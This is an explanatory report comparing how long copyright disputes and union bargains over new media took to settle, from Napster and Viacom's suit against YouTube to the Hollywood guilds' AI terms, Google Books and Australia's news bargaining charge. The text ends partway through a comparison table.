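Napster launched in June 1999. Its software let people copy music files from one another's computers, and a central server kept an index of who had which song. Record labels sued that December. Napster compared itself with Sony in the video recorder case, but the courts saw a difference between taping a programme for oneself and passing copies to many strangers. Napster shut down in 2001.

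Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, said in the 2025 panel discussion that file sharing never had a strong claim to fair use and that courts established this fairly quickly. That left file-sharing companies with little to bargain with. One of them, iMesh, settled in 2004, a year after the record labels sued it. It blocked copyrighted files and sold licensed ones for 99 cents, but few people used it. Others redesigned their software to work without a central index or moved offshore. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that a company could be liable if it deliberately encouraged its users to infringe. LimeWire, one of the last big services, operated until a judge shut it down in 2010. It then agreed to pay the labels $105 million.

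The labels made their important agreement with Apple, a company they were not suing. Apple wanted songs for its iPod, and the labels' sales had been falling steeply since Napster appeared. In April 2003 Apple opened its music store with the major labels' catalogues, and the songs had software locks that controlled copying. The store was a limited experiment because it worked only on Mac computers, which relatively few people owned. After six months the labels let Apple open it to Windows users.

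The lawsuits went on long after Apple's store opened. In the panel discussion, Rosenblatt said they took 11 years to die down, ending with LimeWire's closure. He later published a figure of 12 years with Singer. Neither end date looks final, because in 2026 the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers whose customers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026).

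### YouTube's deals and Viacom's lawsuit

YouTube opened to the public in May 2005, and its users immediately began uploading clips that belonged to other people. The 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act protected such sites if they removed infringing files when an owner complained. They did not have to search for these files, but a site could lose its protection if it knew about particular infringements, and it was unclear how much it had to know.

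The major record labels made deals with YouTube rather than test the question in court, following the model of Warner Music's 2006 deal. Warner supplied its catalogue, and YouTube computed a "fingerprint" of each recording, a set of numbers that stays much the same when someone changes the file format or adds noise. YouTube compared every upload with these fingerprints. When it found a match, it could sell advertising aimed at fans of that music, which fetched higher prices, and share the income with the label. A copyright owner could also have the upload blocked.

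YouTube treated this as a business opportunity and denied that the law required it. In March 2007 Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount Pictures, sued YouTube for $1 billion, arguing that it was liable. The trial court ruled for YouTube in 2010. An appeals court sent the case back in 2012 for a closer look at the facts, and the trial court ruled for YouTube again in 2013. The companies settled in March 2014, seven years after the suit began.

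By then the labels had been earning money from YouTube for more than seven years. But they had signed without a clear right to be paid, and the rulings confirmed that their position was weak. If they rejected YouTube's terms, users would upload the songs anyway, and the labels would have to ask YouTube to remove each copy. The labels' international trade body called the difference between what YouTube and Spotify paid the "value gap".

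The EU wrote Article 17 of its 2019 directive to close that gap by requiring upload services to seek licences for what their users upload. Rosenblatt and Singer report that its main effect has been higher royalties in the contracts that owners signed with YouTube and similar services around the time the directive passed. Their sources include the music publishers' international trade body, which campaigned for stronger rights. If the account is right, the services agreed to higher royalties before every member state had written the rule into its own law, so the prospect of the rule was enough to change the terms.

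### Durations on the three clocks

The table dates webcasting from 1998, when Congress wrote the licence and the first rate period began. It counts the rate cases held every five years as changes to the price, not to the rules.

| Dispute | Start | Launch to industry-wide terms | Launch to legal quiet | Lawsuit to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcasting | 1998 | 4 years, to the first general rates; 11, to the negotiated ones | 11 years, to the second Settlement Act; 20, to the 2018 law on pre-1972 recordings | 2 years, from the 2007 appeal to the 2009 deals |
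| On-demand streaming, recordings | 2001 | none; 7 months until one service had all the major labels | no major change in the rules since launch | no major lawsuit |
| On-demand streaming, songs | 2001 | 7 years, to the agreed rate; 17, to the blanket licence | 17 years | about 3 years, from the 2015 suits to the 2018 Act |
| File sharing and downloads | 1999 | none; 4 years until the major labels licensed Apple | 12 years; 27, to the 2026 Supreme Court ruling | 1 year (iMesh); 5 years (LimeWire); none with Napster |
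| User uploads, US | 2005 | none; 16 months to the first major-label deal | 8 years | 7 years (Viacom) |
| User uploads, EU | 2005 | none; a duty to seek licences after 14 years | 19 years, to the last national law | not applicable |

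## How long have musicians, actors and writers taken to win terms for new media?

American screenwriters won limits on AI in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and film and television actors won theirs six weeks later. The copyright bargains over broadcasting, copying and streaming all took much longer to produce industry-wide terms.

A Hollywood union contract has usually lasted three years, and when it runs out the union can strike. The studios then lose their writers or actors and the strikers lose their pay, so each week of delay hurts both sides. Webcasters, by contrast, could keep playing music while they argued about the price. Writers and performers also rarely own the copyright in their work, so they bargain with an employer for residuals, which are further payments when the company reuses a finished film, programme or script.

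Each case has two durations: the time from a technology's arrival to the first contract term that covered it, and the time from the start of a strike to the agreement that ended it.

### The musicians' recording ban

By the 1940s musicians were losing work to their own records, because radio stations and venues with jukeboxes played them instead of hiring bands. After a 1940 ruling let stations broadcast records they had bought, James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, began talks with the record companies. When the talks failed, he ordered his members to stop recording from 1 August 1942.

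The companies thought Petrillo was bluffing, or that the government would stop him because the country was at war. They had also stockpiled recordings. The Justice Department sued but lost, because federal law barred injunctions in labour disputes. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016), an article for the union's New York branch, dates Petrillo's first proposal to February 1943, six months into the ban. He wanted a fixed royalty on every record, which the union would share out among unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone controlled.

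Decca had a smaller stockpile than its main rivals and accepted the union's terms in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia took the dispute to the National War Labor Board, which ordered the musicians back to work. Petrillo ignored the order, and in October 1944 he turned down a personal request from President Roosevelt. By then Decca and others had been selling new records for a year. RCA and Columbia signed on 11 November 1944, 27 months after the ban began. *Victorious Caesar Petrillo Talks; Hollywood Waits* (Stone, 1944) quoted an RCA manager as saying the only alternative was "to abandon our record business".

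The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record to two cents on a $2 record, 1% of the price in both cases. Petrillo expected $4 million a year, but according to Mars the fund collected only about $4.5 million in total. In 1947 Congress made it a crime for a union to collect money from employers for work not done, and the fund had to close. Petrillo called a second ban on 1 January 1948. It ended that December with a new trust fund, run jointly by the union and the companies, which still pays for free concerts. The radio stations had no part in either deal.

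### Old films on television

Television gave the film studios a new market for old films, but the actors and writers had no contract that covered it. Their claims covered films made since 1948. The actors' union, now SAG-AFTRA after a 2012 merger, dates its first deal to 1952, when the small studio Monogram agreed to pay residuals on 70 films. Two more deals in 1957 covered 94 films from RKO and Warner Bros., but the major studios themselves were still paying nothing.

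Writers struck on 16 January 1960 and actors on 7 March. The actors settled on 18 April, after six weeks. They gave up residuals on every film made before 1960 in return for residuals on later ones and a lump sum for a pension and health plan. SAG-AFTRA puts the sum at $2.25 million and National Geographic at $2.65 million. Many actors thought their union's president, Ronald Reagan, had conceded too much, since the pre-1960 films were the ones the studios already had available to sell. The writers stayed out until 12 June. *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains*, published by the eastern branch of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), lists their main gain as 1.2% of the licence fee when a studio licensed a film to television.

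After 1960, the unions no longer had to establish that reuse deserved payment. In 1980, actors struck for a share of videocassette and pay-television income. In a newspaper column during the strike, quoted in CAFE's *The Video Future Is So Huge*, the actor Ed Asner argued that producers "would merely be applying the existing policy" to a new field. The strike lasted three months and won the actors their share.

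### The home video formula

Writers had terms for videocassettes before most people had heard of them. WGA East credits a four-month strike in 1973 with winning 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts from cassettes and pay television, two years before Sony's Betamax went on sale. (A residuals timeline from the WGA (2022) gives 1971.)

The early start did not help much, because the two sides later disagreed about whether the 1.2% applied to the distributor's gross or the producer's gross. The distributor's gross is what the company selling the cassettes takes in. The producer's gross is the part credited to the production side, which the studios treated as 20% of the distributor's gross, so the same percentage of it is worth a fifth as much.

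The directors accepted the studios' method in 1984. Their contract gave them 1.5% of the first $1 million of the producer's gross and 1.8% after that, equal to 0.3% and 0.36% of the distributor's gross. The writers struck over the issue in 1985 but gave in after two weeks, with the directors already signed and their own members divided. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Striking Film, TV Writers Vote on New 3-Year Contract*, they dropped the 1.2% claim and an arbitration case over earlier sales after the studios agreed to put $1 million into a health plan for freelance writers. The actors conceded the same point in 1986 for a lump sum of $3 million, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

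These sums were tiny compared with what the formula later cost the guilds. HuffPost's *Reflections on Residuals* estimated that American shops sold $16.5 billion of DVDs in 2006, of which the studios received about half. Each guild's share was between $25 million and $30 million at rates of 0.3% to 0.36%, but would have been $99 million at 1.2%.

The unions could not get the formula changed. Carl Gottlieb, a member of the writers' negotiating committee, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Then -- and now* that guild officers spent two years teaching members about the formula before the 1988 strike, which lasted 22 weeks. In 2004 the writers worked for five months without a contract, partly because of DVD residuals, according to the screenwriter John August. The formula still applied to discs in 2007, when the studios proposed using it for films and programmes sold as downloads.

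### The 100-day strike over the internet

The writers' 2001 contract gave them 1.2% of the licence fee for films and programmes rented over the internet. It did not cover advertising-funded streaming or most work made for the internet, and these gaps seemed more urgent after Apple announced in 2006 that it would sell films online. Talks in 2007 lasted three months and collapsed in October. The writers struck on 5 November, reached a deal on 9 February 2008 and went back to work three days later.

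WGA's *How the Web Was Won*, which the union published for its 2023 contract campaign, compares the studios' last offer before the strike with the final deal:

| Use | Offer, 4 November 2007 | Deal, 9 February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of downloads | 0.3% and 0.36% of distributor's gross | 0.65% and 0.7% |
| Download rentals | 1.2% of distributor's gross | 1.2% |
| Films streamed with advertising | nothing | 1.2% of distributor's gross |
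| TV programmes streamed with advertising, after the first year | 0.24% of distributor's gross | 2% |
| Work made for the internet | only dramas derived from programmes already under contract | all but the lowest-budget productions |

The strike doubled the rate for downloads, though it stayed well below the 1.2% that writers had wanted for cassettes. The item in the last row proved more valuable, because by 2021 nearly half of television employment was on series made for streaming. Writers won minimum pay for expensive streaming series in 2014, better residuals in 2017 and 2020, and a bonus for widely watched programmes in 2023.

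Streaming terms therefore kept improving, unlike cassette terms. This is probably because streaming services hired writers to make new programmes, so a strike could halt production. Cassettes mostly carried films that the studios had already finished.

### AI in the contracts of 2023 to 2025

The writers' 2023 strike lasted 148 days and the actors' strike 118. Both were also about streaming pay and other matters, so AI explains only part of their length. The studios had not wanted to write rules for a technology they were barely using. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studios have always been reluctant to do this, but the writers won terms for cassettes in 1973 and for the internet in 2001, which suggests that "always" is too strong.

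Under the writers' contract, a studio must tell writers when material it gives them was produced by AI, and it can't require them to use AI tools. The actors' terms mostly concern digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes replicas that a studio makes in connection with a performer's job on a film from those created independently. Both kinds require the performer's informed consent, but a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't allow a replica, as SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in answers to members' questions.

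Video game performers took much longer. They struck in July 2024, after more than a year and a half of talks, and ratified a contract 348 days later, in July 2025. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. AI was the main issue, but the industry's previous strike, in 2016 and 2017, lasted 340 days, before generative AI was a concern. A likelier reason for the length is that game companies can keep working on code and artwork for months without performers, while a film shoot stops without its actors.

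By contrast, the commercials agreement described in *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025) set rules for replicas without a strike.

### The 2026 contracts and payment for training

All three Hollywood guilds reached agreements in 2026 before their old contracts expired. The writers reached a deal after three weeks of talks and ratified it on 24 April, a week before their old contract ended. The actors reached a deal on 2 May and ratified it on 4 June, before their old contract expired at the end of the month. More than 90% of voters approved it, on a turnout of about 19% (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The directors ratified theirs on 25 June (Ray, 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*).

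The studios wanted four-year contracts instead of three-year ones and paid for the extra year. The writers got $280 million in new contributions to their health plan, which had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years.

The actors' contract makes several of the 2023 terms stricter, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

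- A producer that uses an independently created replica must pay at least the daily rate for an actor, plus residuals where a human would earn them. Before, the price was open to negotiation.
- A producer needs consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, for films that start shooting from July 2027. The 2023 contract allowed this without consent.
- During a strike, a producer can't use a replica to do work that the performer could refuse to do.

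The actors did not get the payment they wanted for fully synthetic performers, which resemble no particular person. Their proposal, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, would have charged producers what a human would have earned. The studios rejected it because they were not yet using such performers. They agreed instead that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", which the contract does not define, and that they will bargain with the union first. If the two sides disagree, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator, and these may exceed what a human would have earned. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay will deter producers.

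Neither the writers nor the actors won a fixed payment for AI training. According to the WGA's summary of its contract, a studio must notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. A similar clause for actors applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio for a licence to train a system open to the public. Under that clause, a studio would not have to notify the actors if it trained its own model or if an AI company used its films without a licence.

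TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the studios refused to set a price for AI training, saying that none of them was about to sign a licence. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had ended when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. The contracts run until the spring and summer of 2030, so a standard training payment will probably not exist before then, seven and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. A studio could still agree sooner to share the income from a particular licence.

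### How the durations compare

The table uses 1948 for television, because the unions' claims went back to that year, and November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, for AI.

| Bargain | Technology's arrival to first term | Strike to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians, records | 42 years (1901 to Decca's 1943 deal) | 27 months; 13 for Decca |
| Actors, films on television | 12 years; 4 to the Monogram deal | 6 weeks |
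| Writers, films on television | 12 years | 148 days |
| Writers, home video | 2 years before Betamax | 4 months (1973) |
| Actors, home video | 5 years | 3 months |
| Writers, internet | 2 years from Apple's film downloads; rentals covered 5 years before them | 100 days |
| Writers, AI | 10 months | 148 days |
| Film and television actors, AI | 11 months | 118 days |
| Video game performers, AI | 31 months | 348 days |
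| Writers and actors, payment for AI training | none after 4 years | no strike over it |

Six of the nine completed bargains produced a first term within six years (two ordinary contract cycles). The three that took longer are the oldest. The median strike lasted about four months. By comparison, Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube took seven years to settle, and the publishers' case against Texaco took ten.

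The nine are not really independent. The same studios bargain with each guild in turn, and the first deal often becomes the pattern for the rest, as the home video formula did. The unions also wrote most of these histories, and they have more reason to record the new media they won terms for than the ones they missed.

### Renewals and first bargains

Most of these unions were renewing contracts with companies that already employed their members and, after 1960, paid residuals. Most copyright owners have no such relationship with AI companies, so a first bargain may be harder to reach than these renewals were.

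The history mostly supports this objection. Hollywood's screenwriters organised a guild in 1933 but had no contract with the studios until 1941. The musicians' first recording ban lasted 27 months, while the second, which only had to replace an existing fund, lasted less than 12. Actors waited 12 years for the major studios to pay them for films shown on television, but only five for films on cassette.

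A renewal can still be slow, as the video game strike showed. How much a stoppage costs the company seems to matter at least as much as whether the deal is a renewal. Decca and RCA faced the same demand from Petrillo, the musicians' union leader, in 1943, and Decca, which had fewer records in reserve, gave in 14 months sooner.

Payment for AI training will be hard to win through union contracts, because writers and actors can shut down a studio but can't strike against an AI developer that has never employed them. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA left the question of training to the courts and the Copyright Office, and said it could reopen the issue if they found that training requires consent. Authors and visual artists, who mostly have no union contract covering their work, have gone to court. The contracts are a reasonable guide to how soon employers will accept rules on their own use of AI, but little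 evidence of when AI developers will pay for what they train on.

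## Why did some negotiations fail or stall?

Two sides usually settle when each expects a deal to leave it better off than a fight would. Economists expressed this as a short formula in the early 1970s. The formula works well for an ordinary lawsuit between two companies, but less well when thousands of owners have to agree or when the law already lets the user avoid paying. Most of the bargains that failed had one of those two problems.

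### The standard model of settlement

Suppose a copyright owner sues a technology company. The formula needs five numbers:

- J is the sum the court will award if the owner wins.
- Pp is the owner's estimate of its own chance of winning (the first P stands for probability, the second for plaintiff).
- Pd is the company's estimate of the same thing, the chance that the owner wins (d for defendant).
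- Cp and Cd are what the owner and the company would each spend on fighting to the end.

By going to trial, the owner expects to end up with Pp × J − Cp, so it won't accept less than that. The company expects a trial to cost it Pd × J + Cd, so it won't pay more. A deal is possible only if the owner's minimum is no higher than the company's maximum, and rearranging that condition gives:

(Pp − Pd) × J ≤ Cp + Cd

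The left side is the difference, in dollars, between the trial outcomes the two parties expect, and the right side is what they would save by avoiding a trial.

Suppose a case is worth $1 billion and each side would spend $50 million on it. At first the owner thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, while the company thinks the owner has a 40% chance. After a judge rules on an important question, the estimates move to 55% and 47%.

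| | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in expectations, (Pp − Pd) × J | $200 million | $80 million |
| Joint cost of fighting, Cp + Cd | $100 million | $100 million |
| Least the owner will accept | $550 million | $500 million |
| Most the company will pay | $450 million | $520 million |
| Is a deal possible? | no | yes, between $500 million and $520 million |

So a strong case is not hard to settle if both sides know it is strong. If both put the owner's chances at 90%, they can settle for about $900 million. Optimism on both sides prevents a deal, and it matters more when more money is at stake. With the original estimates of 60% and 40%, a case worth $400 million could settle, because the two sides' valuations would differ by only $80 million.

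The oil company Texaco settled with the journal publishers only after losing twice in court, and Viacom settled with YouTube after the trial court had ruled against Viacom a second time. In both cases the rulings left much less to disagree about.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes one owner and one user. The odds of a complete deal fall quickly as the number of owners who can refuse grows. If each owner is independently 95% likely to agree, ten owners will all agree about 60% of the time, and fifty owners only about 8% of the time. An owner who knows that theirs is the last signature needed can also hold out for more. Collective and compulsory licences avoid this problem by removing the individual veto.

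It also assumes that a settlement affects nobody else. In the example, the most the company would pay was only $20 million above the least the other side would accept. If the company expects a settlement to encourage $30 million in claims from other owners, the most it will pay falls to $490 million, and no deal is possible. Owners, in turn, worry that if they give one user a discount, the next will ask for the same price. The webcasting law of 2008 addressed this by barring anyone from citing a deal in a later rate case without both sides' consent.

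Organizations that expect to face the same dispute repeatedly, which litigation scholars call repeat players, may fight a case that is worth little in itself. The publishers who sued Texaco and the medical library that refused to pay two cents a page were both thinking about later bargains.

The formula is least useful when the law clearly favors the user. If both parties put the owner's chance of winning at zero, the gap between their estimates is also zero, so the condition for a deal is met. But the owner has no credible threat to sue, so the price is zero too. To get paid, the owner has to change the law or find something else the user wants.

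### Payment for records on American radio

American AM and FM stations pay songwriters but owe nothing to the performers and labels who made the recordings. Performers have been trying to change this since the 1930s. In 1937 the bandleader Fred Waring persuaded Pennsylvania's highest court that he could stop a station from playing records he had marked as not licensed for broadcast. In 1940 a federal appeals court ruled that stations could play such records, and after that performers needed Congress to change the law.

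Record labels and musicians were poorly placed to persuade Congress because they were divided. According to Rosenblatt and Singer, the labels at first claimed the whole copyright because they hired the musicians. That claim became harder to defend once the industry had big stars, and the labels suggested that they keep the rights over copying and performers get the rights over broadcasts. The musicians' union was also split between members who made records and members who didn't. The 1971 law on recordings left out the performance right. In 1978 the head of the Copyright Office recommended adding it, but Congress did not act.

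The two sides came closest to a deal in 2010. The judiciary committees of both houses of Congress had approved a royalty bill the year before, and the broadcasters' association offered about 1% of stations' revenue, roughly $100 million a year, as part of a package that would have put FM receivers in mobile phones. They could not agree on the final terms, and the threat of legislation faded. Some stations have paid voluntarily when a label offered something in return. In 2012 Clear Channel, then the largest station owner, agreed to share its broadcast revenue with Big Machine, Taylor Swift's label. In exchange, it could pay Big Machine a share of revenue for online plays instead of a fee for each play.

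The current bill, the American Music Fairness Act, would give the owners of recordings a performance right, and so a royalty, on AM and FM radio. ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026) counted roughly a dozen co-sponsors in July, compared with 370 for a bill broadcasters want that would require AM radios in new cars. Supporters of the royalty have tried to tie the two bills together, which would give stations a reason to bargain, but Curtis Le Geyt, who heads the National Association of Broadcasters, said the idea was getting little traction. He said of the royalty talks that "there has been no movement", and blamed the recording industry for offering nothing except its own bill. His members would pay the royalty, so he is not a neutral judge of who is at fault.

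Performers have a new argument for the bill because an EU proposal would take about $300 million a year in royalties away from American artists, according to Houghton (2026), in *US Coalition Fights to Save $300M in EU Music Royalties*. Some countries already withhold radio royalties from American performers because American stations pay nothing to performers from those countries. Gene Simmons of Kiss and 57 other artists cited the threatened loss when they urged Congress to pass the bill (Houghton, 2026, *58 Music Icons Demand Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms*). The proposal would make inaction more costly for American artists, but not for the stations.

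After the November elections, the broadcasters were still working on the car radio bill. *Radio Races Capitol Hill's Lame Duck Clock to Pass AM Act* (Coats, 2026) lists station ownership rules and AI as the broadcasters' other priorities. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and the royalty's sponsors would then have to reintroduce theirs.

The talks have stalled for so long because stations already get what they want without a deal. A station that refuses to negotiate can keep playing records for free, and no court can make it pay. The association represents more than 8,300 stations, which gives it a local voice in most of the country. The labels want their records on the air and have never been keen to withhold them.

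### The Google Books settlement

In 2004 Google began scanning whole libraries without asking the copyright holders. Its search engine showed readers short extracts of books still in copyright. The Authors Guild sued in September 2005, and five large publishers sued a month later. Google said scanning for search was fair use, and nobody knew whether a court would agree.

In October 2008, three years after the first suit, the parties reached a deal that went far beyond search. Google would pay $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned without permission. It could sell access to the scanned books, including subscriptions for libraries. As Samuelson describes the terms, 63% of the revenue would go to a new Book Rights Registry, which would pay the copyright owners, and Google would keep 37%. The deal covered out-of-print books automatically unless their owners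 objected.

The authors' case was a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone in the same position. A settlement binds every member of the class who doesn't opt out, so a judge has to find it fair. Binding everyone made the deal so valuable because many old books are orphans, meaning that nobody can find the owner, and Google could never have licensed those one at a time. It also made the deal vulnerable, because people who had never heard of the negotiations would be giving up rights.

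About 6,800 authors and other owners opted out of the Google Books settlement. The Justice Department objected on antitrust and copyright grounds, as did the French and German governments and some of Google's competitors. The parties removed most foreign books from the deal in November 2009, but Judge Denny Chin rejected it in March 2011. He noted that the lawsuit concerned scanning and short extracts, while the settlement would let Google sell whole books. It would also give Google an advantage in orphan books that no competitor could match, because their missing owners would never opt out. He thought Congress should decide how to handle orphan books, and suggested that the parties might try again with a deal that owners had to opt into.

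An opt-in deal would have left Google without the orphan books, whose copyright owners can't be found, and the parties never agreed on one. The publishers settled privately with Google in October 2012, and each could choose whether to remove its books. The authors continued their lawsuit, and in November 2013 Judge Chin ruled that Google's scanning and extracts were fair use. An appeals court upheld the ruling in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. Noti-Victor now lists Google Books among the services that pay no royalties.

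The deal met the formula's condition, because both sides preferred the 2008 terms to a trial. It failed because it needed the consent of people who hadn't taken part in the negotiations, and because it tried to settle a much larger question than the lawsuit had raised. A settlement limited to scanning and search would probably have had a better chance of approval, though it would have been worth less to both sides. Seven years later, the authors had neither the cash nor the 63% of future sales that the 2008 deal had promised them.

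The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence that would have achieved some of the same things through legislation. According to Samuelson, an overwhelming majority of respondents opposed it. Owners, libraries and readers still disagreed about who should control old books, even with no judge involved.

### Britain's code on copyright and AI

Britain tried to settle the copyright dispute over AI training by getting the parties to write a voluntary code. English law has some exceptions to copyright, but Slaughter and May's *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* calls them too narrow to help most AI developers. In 2022 the government proposed a much broader exception that would have let anyone mine text and data they could lawfully read, for any purpose. Owners could not have contracted out of it. The music and publishing industries objected strongly, and the government dropped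 the plan in favour of a code, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI*.

The UK's Intellectual Property Office, which runs copyright policy, began hosting a working group in June 2023. The Next Web's *UK fails to reach consensus on AI copyright code* (2024) lists Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Stability AI, the BBC, the British Library and the Financial Times among the participants. Linklaters' *UK fails to agree AI copyright code of practice* describes the group's aim as making licences for text and data mining easier to get.

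According to Pinsent Masons, the full group last met on 12 October 2023, four months after it started. A spokesperson for the Office told the law firm that the discussions had "been challenging". On 6 February 2024 the government announced that the group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code" (Mishcon de Reya, *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright/AI Code of Practice*, 2024).

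The parties were far apart. According to the government summary quoted in Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024), copyright owners wanted an assurance that they would keep control of their work, while developers wanted easy access to large amounts of good data. Kluwer Copyright Blog also criticises how the Intellectual Property Office chose and ran the group, and points out that people on opposite sides of copyright disputes generally don't get on.

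Better chairing would probably not have saved the code, because neither side lost anything when the talks ended. Copyright owners kept a law that already required permission for most commercial AI training in Britain, and they had just defeated an attempt to weaken it. Developers could train their models abroad and had reason to hope that the government would try again to loosen the law. In the formula's terms, both sides were optimistic about the alternative to a deal, and neither was spending much while it waited.

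Some voluntary agreements have been reached under outside pressure. American teachers and publishers agreed on photocopying guidelines in 1976, when a bill was about to pass, and the cable operators who accepted the 1971 compromise had to worry about the FCC. The British group negotiating an AI code of conduct had no such pressure, and neither did the Conference on Fair Use. A lawyer at Addleshaw Goddard told City AM's *AI code of conduct 'always doomed to fail' say UK lawyers* that it was a mistake to expect AI companies to produce a voluntary code, which is a little too strong as a general rule given the 1976 guidelines.

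In December 2024 the government tried again, proposing an exception that would have let developers train on any work unless the owner had opted out. Writers, musicians and other artists campaigned against that too. By May 2026 ministers had abandoned it as their preferred option, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that consultation had revealed significant disagreement, according to Digital Watch's *UK drops AI copyright opt-out plan amid growing industry divide*. In four years the government had tried a broad exception, a voluntary code and an opt-out, and the law on training had not changed.

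### Paying for news in Australia and Canada

News publishers argue that search engines and social networks sell advertising around their stories and should share the income. The platforms reply that they send publishers readers for free. Copyright gives publishers little help, because a link or a headline usually doesn't infringe it, so publishers have asked governments to require the platforms to pay.

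Australia first asked for a voluntary scheme in 2019, but the platforms did not cooperate, according to Henderson in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*. She is an opposition senator whose coalition was in government at the time. In February 2021 Parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code, which let the Treasurer designate a platform that then had to bargain with registered news businesses. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and an arbitrator would have to pick one. This discourages extreme offers, because the arbitrator will probably choose the other side's.

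Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week that February, and restored it after the government amended the bill. One change required the Treasurer to consider the deals a platform had already made before designating it. The prospect of arbitration was enough to get Google and Facebook to make deals. Henderson puts the number at more than 30, reportedly worth about A$250 million a year in total, and says Google made about 70% of them. The Treasurer never designated a platform, so no arbitrator heard a case.

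But in 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would not renew its agreements. Google's continued, but Henderson says they were "allowed to wilt on the vine". She also accuses Meta of breaking the law, which seems wrong, since the code required only designated platforms to bargain. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have removed news again and owed nothing.

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, covered large platforms automatically instead of waiting for a minister to name them. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram, and The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* treats the ban as the background to Australia's later change of approach. Google kept carrying news after the government agreed that November to accept C$100 million a year, paid to a single organisation that would share it among publishers.

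Meta settled under Australia's law but refused to settle under a similar Canadian law two years later. In Australia it could avoid arbitration by choosing its partners and agreeing to fixed sums. The Canadian law would have exposed it to claims from every eligible publisher. By 2023 other governments were also considering laws like Australia's, so paying in Canada would have strengthened later demands for payment elsewhere. Meta's interest in news also fell between 2021 and 2023, so the differences between the laws don't fully explain its decision. Google had more to lose by dropping news, because people use search engines to look for it and a search engine without news is a worse product.

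Australia then tried to stop platforms from avoiding deals by dropping news. The government announced a new scheme in December 2024, and Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026. Platforms with more than A$250 million in local digital advertising revenue, and enough users, now owe a charge of 2.75% of that revenue even if they carry no news. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, calls the charge "a price on refusing to negotiate". Platforms can cancel it by making deals with at least eight news businesses.

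The law makes deals cheaper than the charge. A dollar paid to a large publisher cancels $1.50 of the charge, and a dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one cancels $2. Consider a platform with A$1 billion in relevant revenue:

- Its charge is A$27.5 million.
- It can cancel all of that with about A$18.3 million in deals with large publishers, or A$13.75 million in deals with small ones.
- If it refuses to deal, it pays 50% more than it would have paid large publishers, the figure the assistant treasurer gave to Australian Treasury (2026) interviewers, and the government passes the money to news businesses.
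- No single publisher's deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge, so the platform can't finish the job with one large cheque.

Under the scheme, a platform must also complete its deals before its financial reporting period ends if they are to count for that period, according to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*. For a company whose accounts run to 31 December, the next deadline is four months after the law took effect.

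Publishers argued about the design. News Corp and Nine complained that requiring more deals would leave less money for each publisher, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted that two or three large companies could still take a quarter each under the final rules. Henderson objected to the total. The government had forecast A$200 million to A$250 million a year at a rate of 2.5%, which a late amendment raised to 2.75%. That forecast was no more than the 2021 deals had been worth.

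The charge may not persuade a platform that cares more about other countries than about Australia. PIJI reported that Scott Purcell, who runs an Australian publisher, thought no platform would trade "a global precedent for a discount here". If he is right, platforms will pay the charge and publishers will get the money through a government formula instead of contracts. The draft law also carries a political risk, as the White House called it "foreign extortion", according to Gray (2026) in *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice*. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, says in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that the law breaches Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, and it wants Washington to prepare a response.

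The law excludes search services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026). The law still covers conventional search engines that add AI summaries.

### Which features go with speed?

The table compares fourteen bargains on five features: how many parties had to agree, what the law required before the deal, what would happen if talks failed, whether there was a deadline, and whether failure could close or badly damage the user's business. "Few" means a handful of companies or organisations could make the deal. If a feature changed during a dispute, the table gives its state near the end.

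| Bargain | Years from launch to terms | Parties | Did the law require payment? | If talks failed | Deadline | Threat to user's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs on records | 8 | many | no | new Act | yes | yes |
| Songs on radio | 21 | few | yes | lawsuits | yes | yes |
| Cable television | 28 | many | no | new Act, FCC limits | yes | yes |
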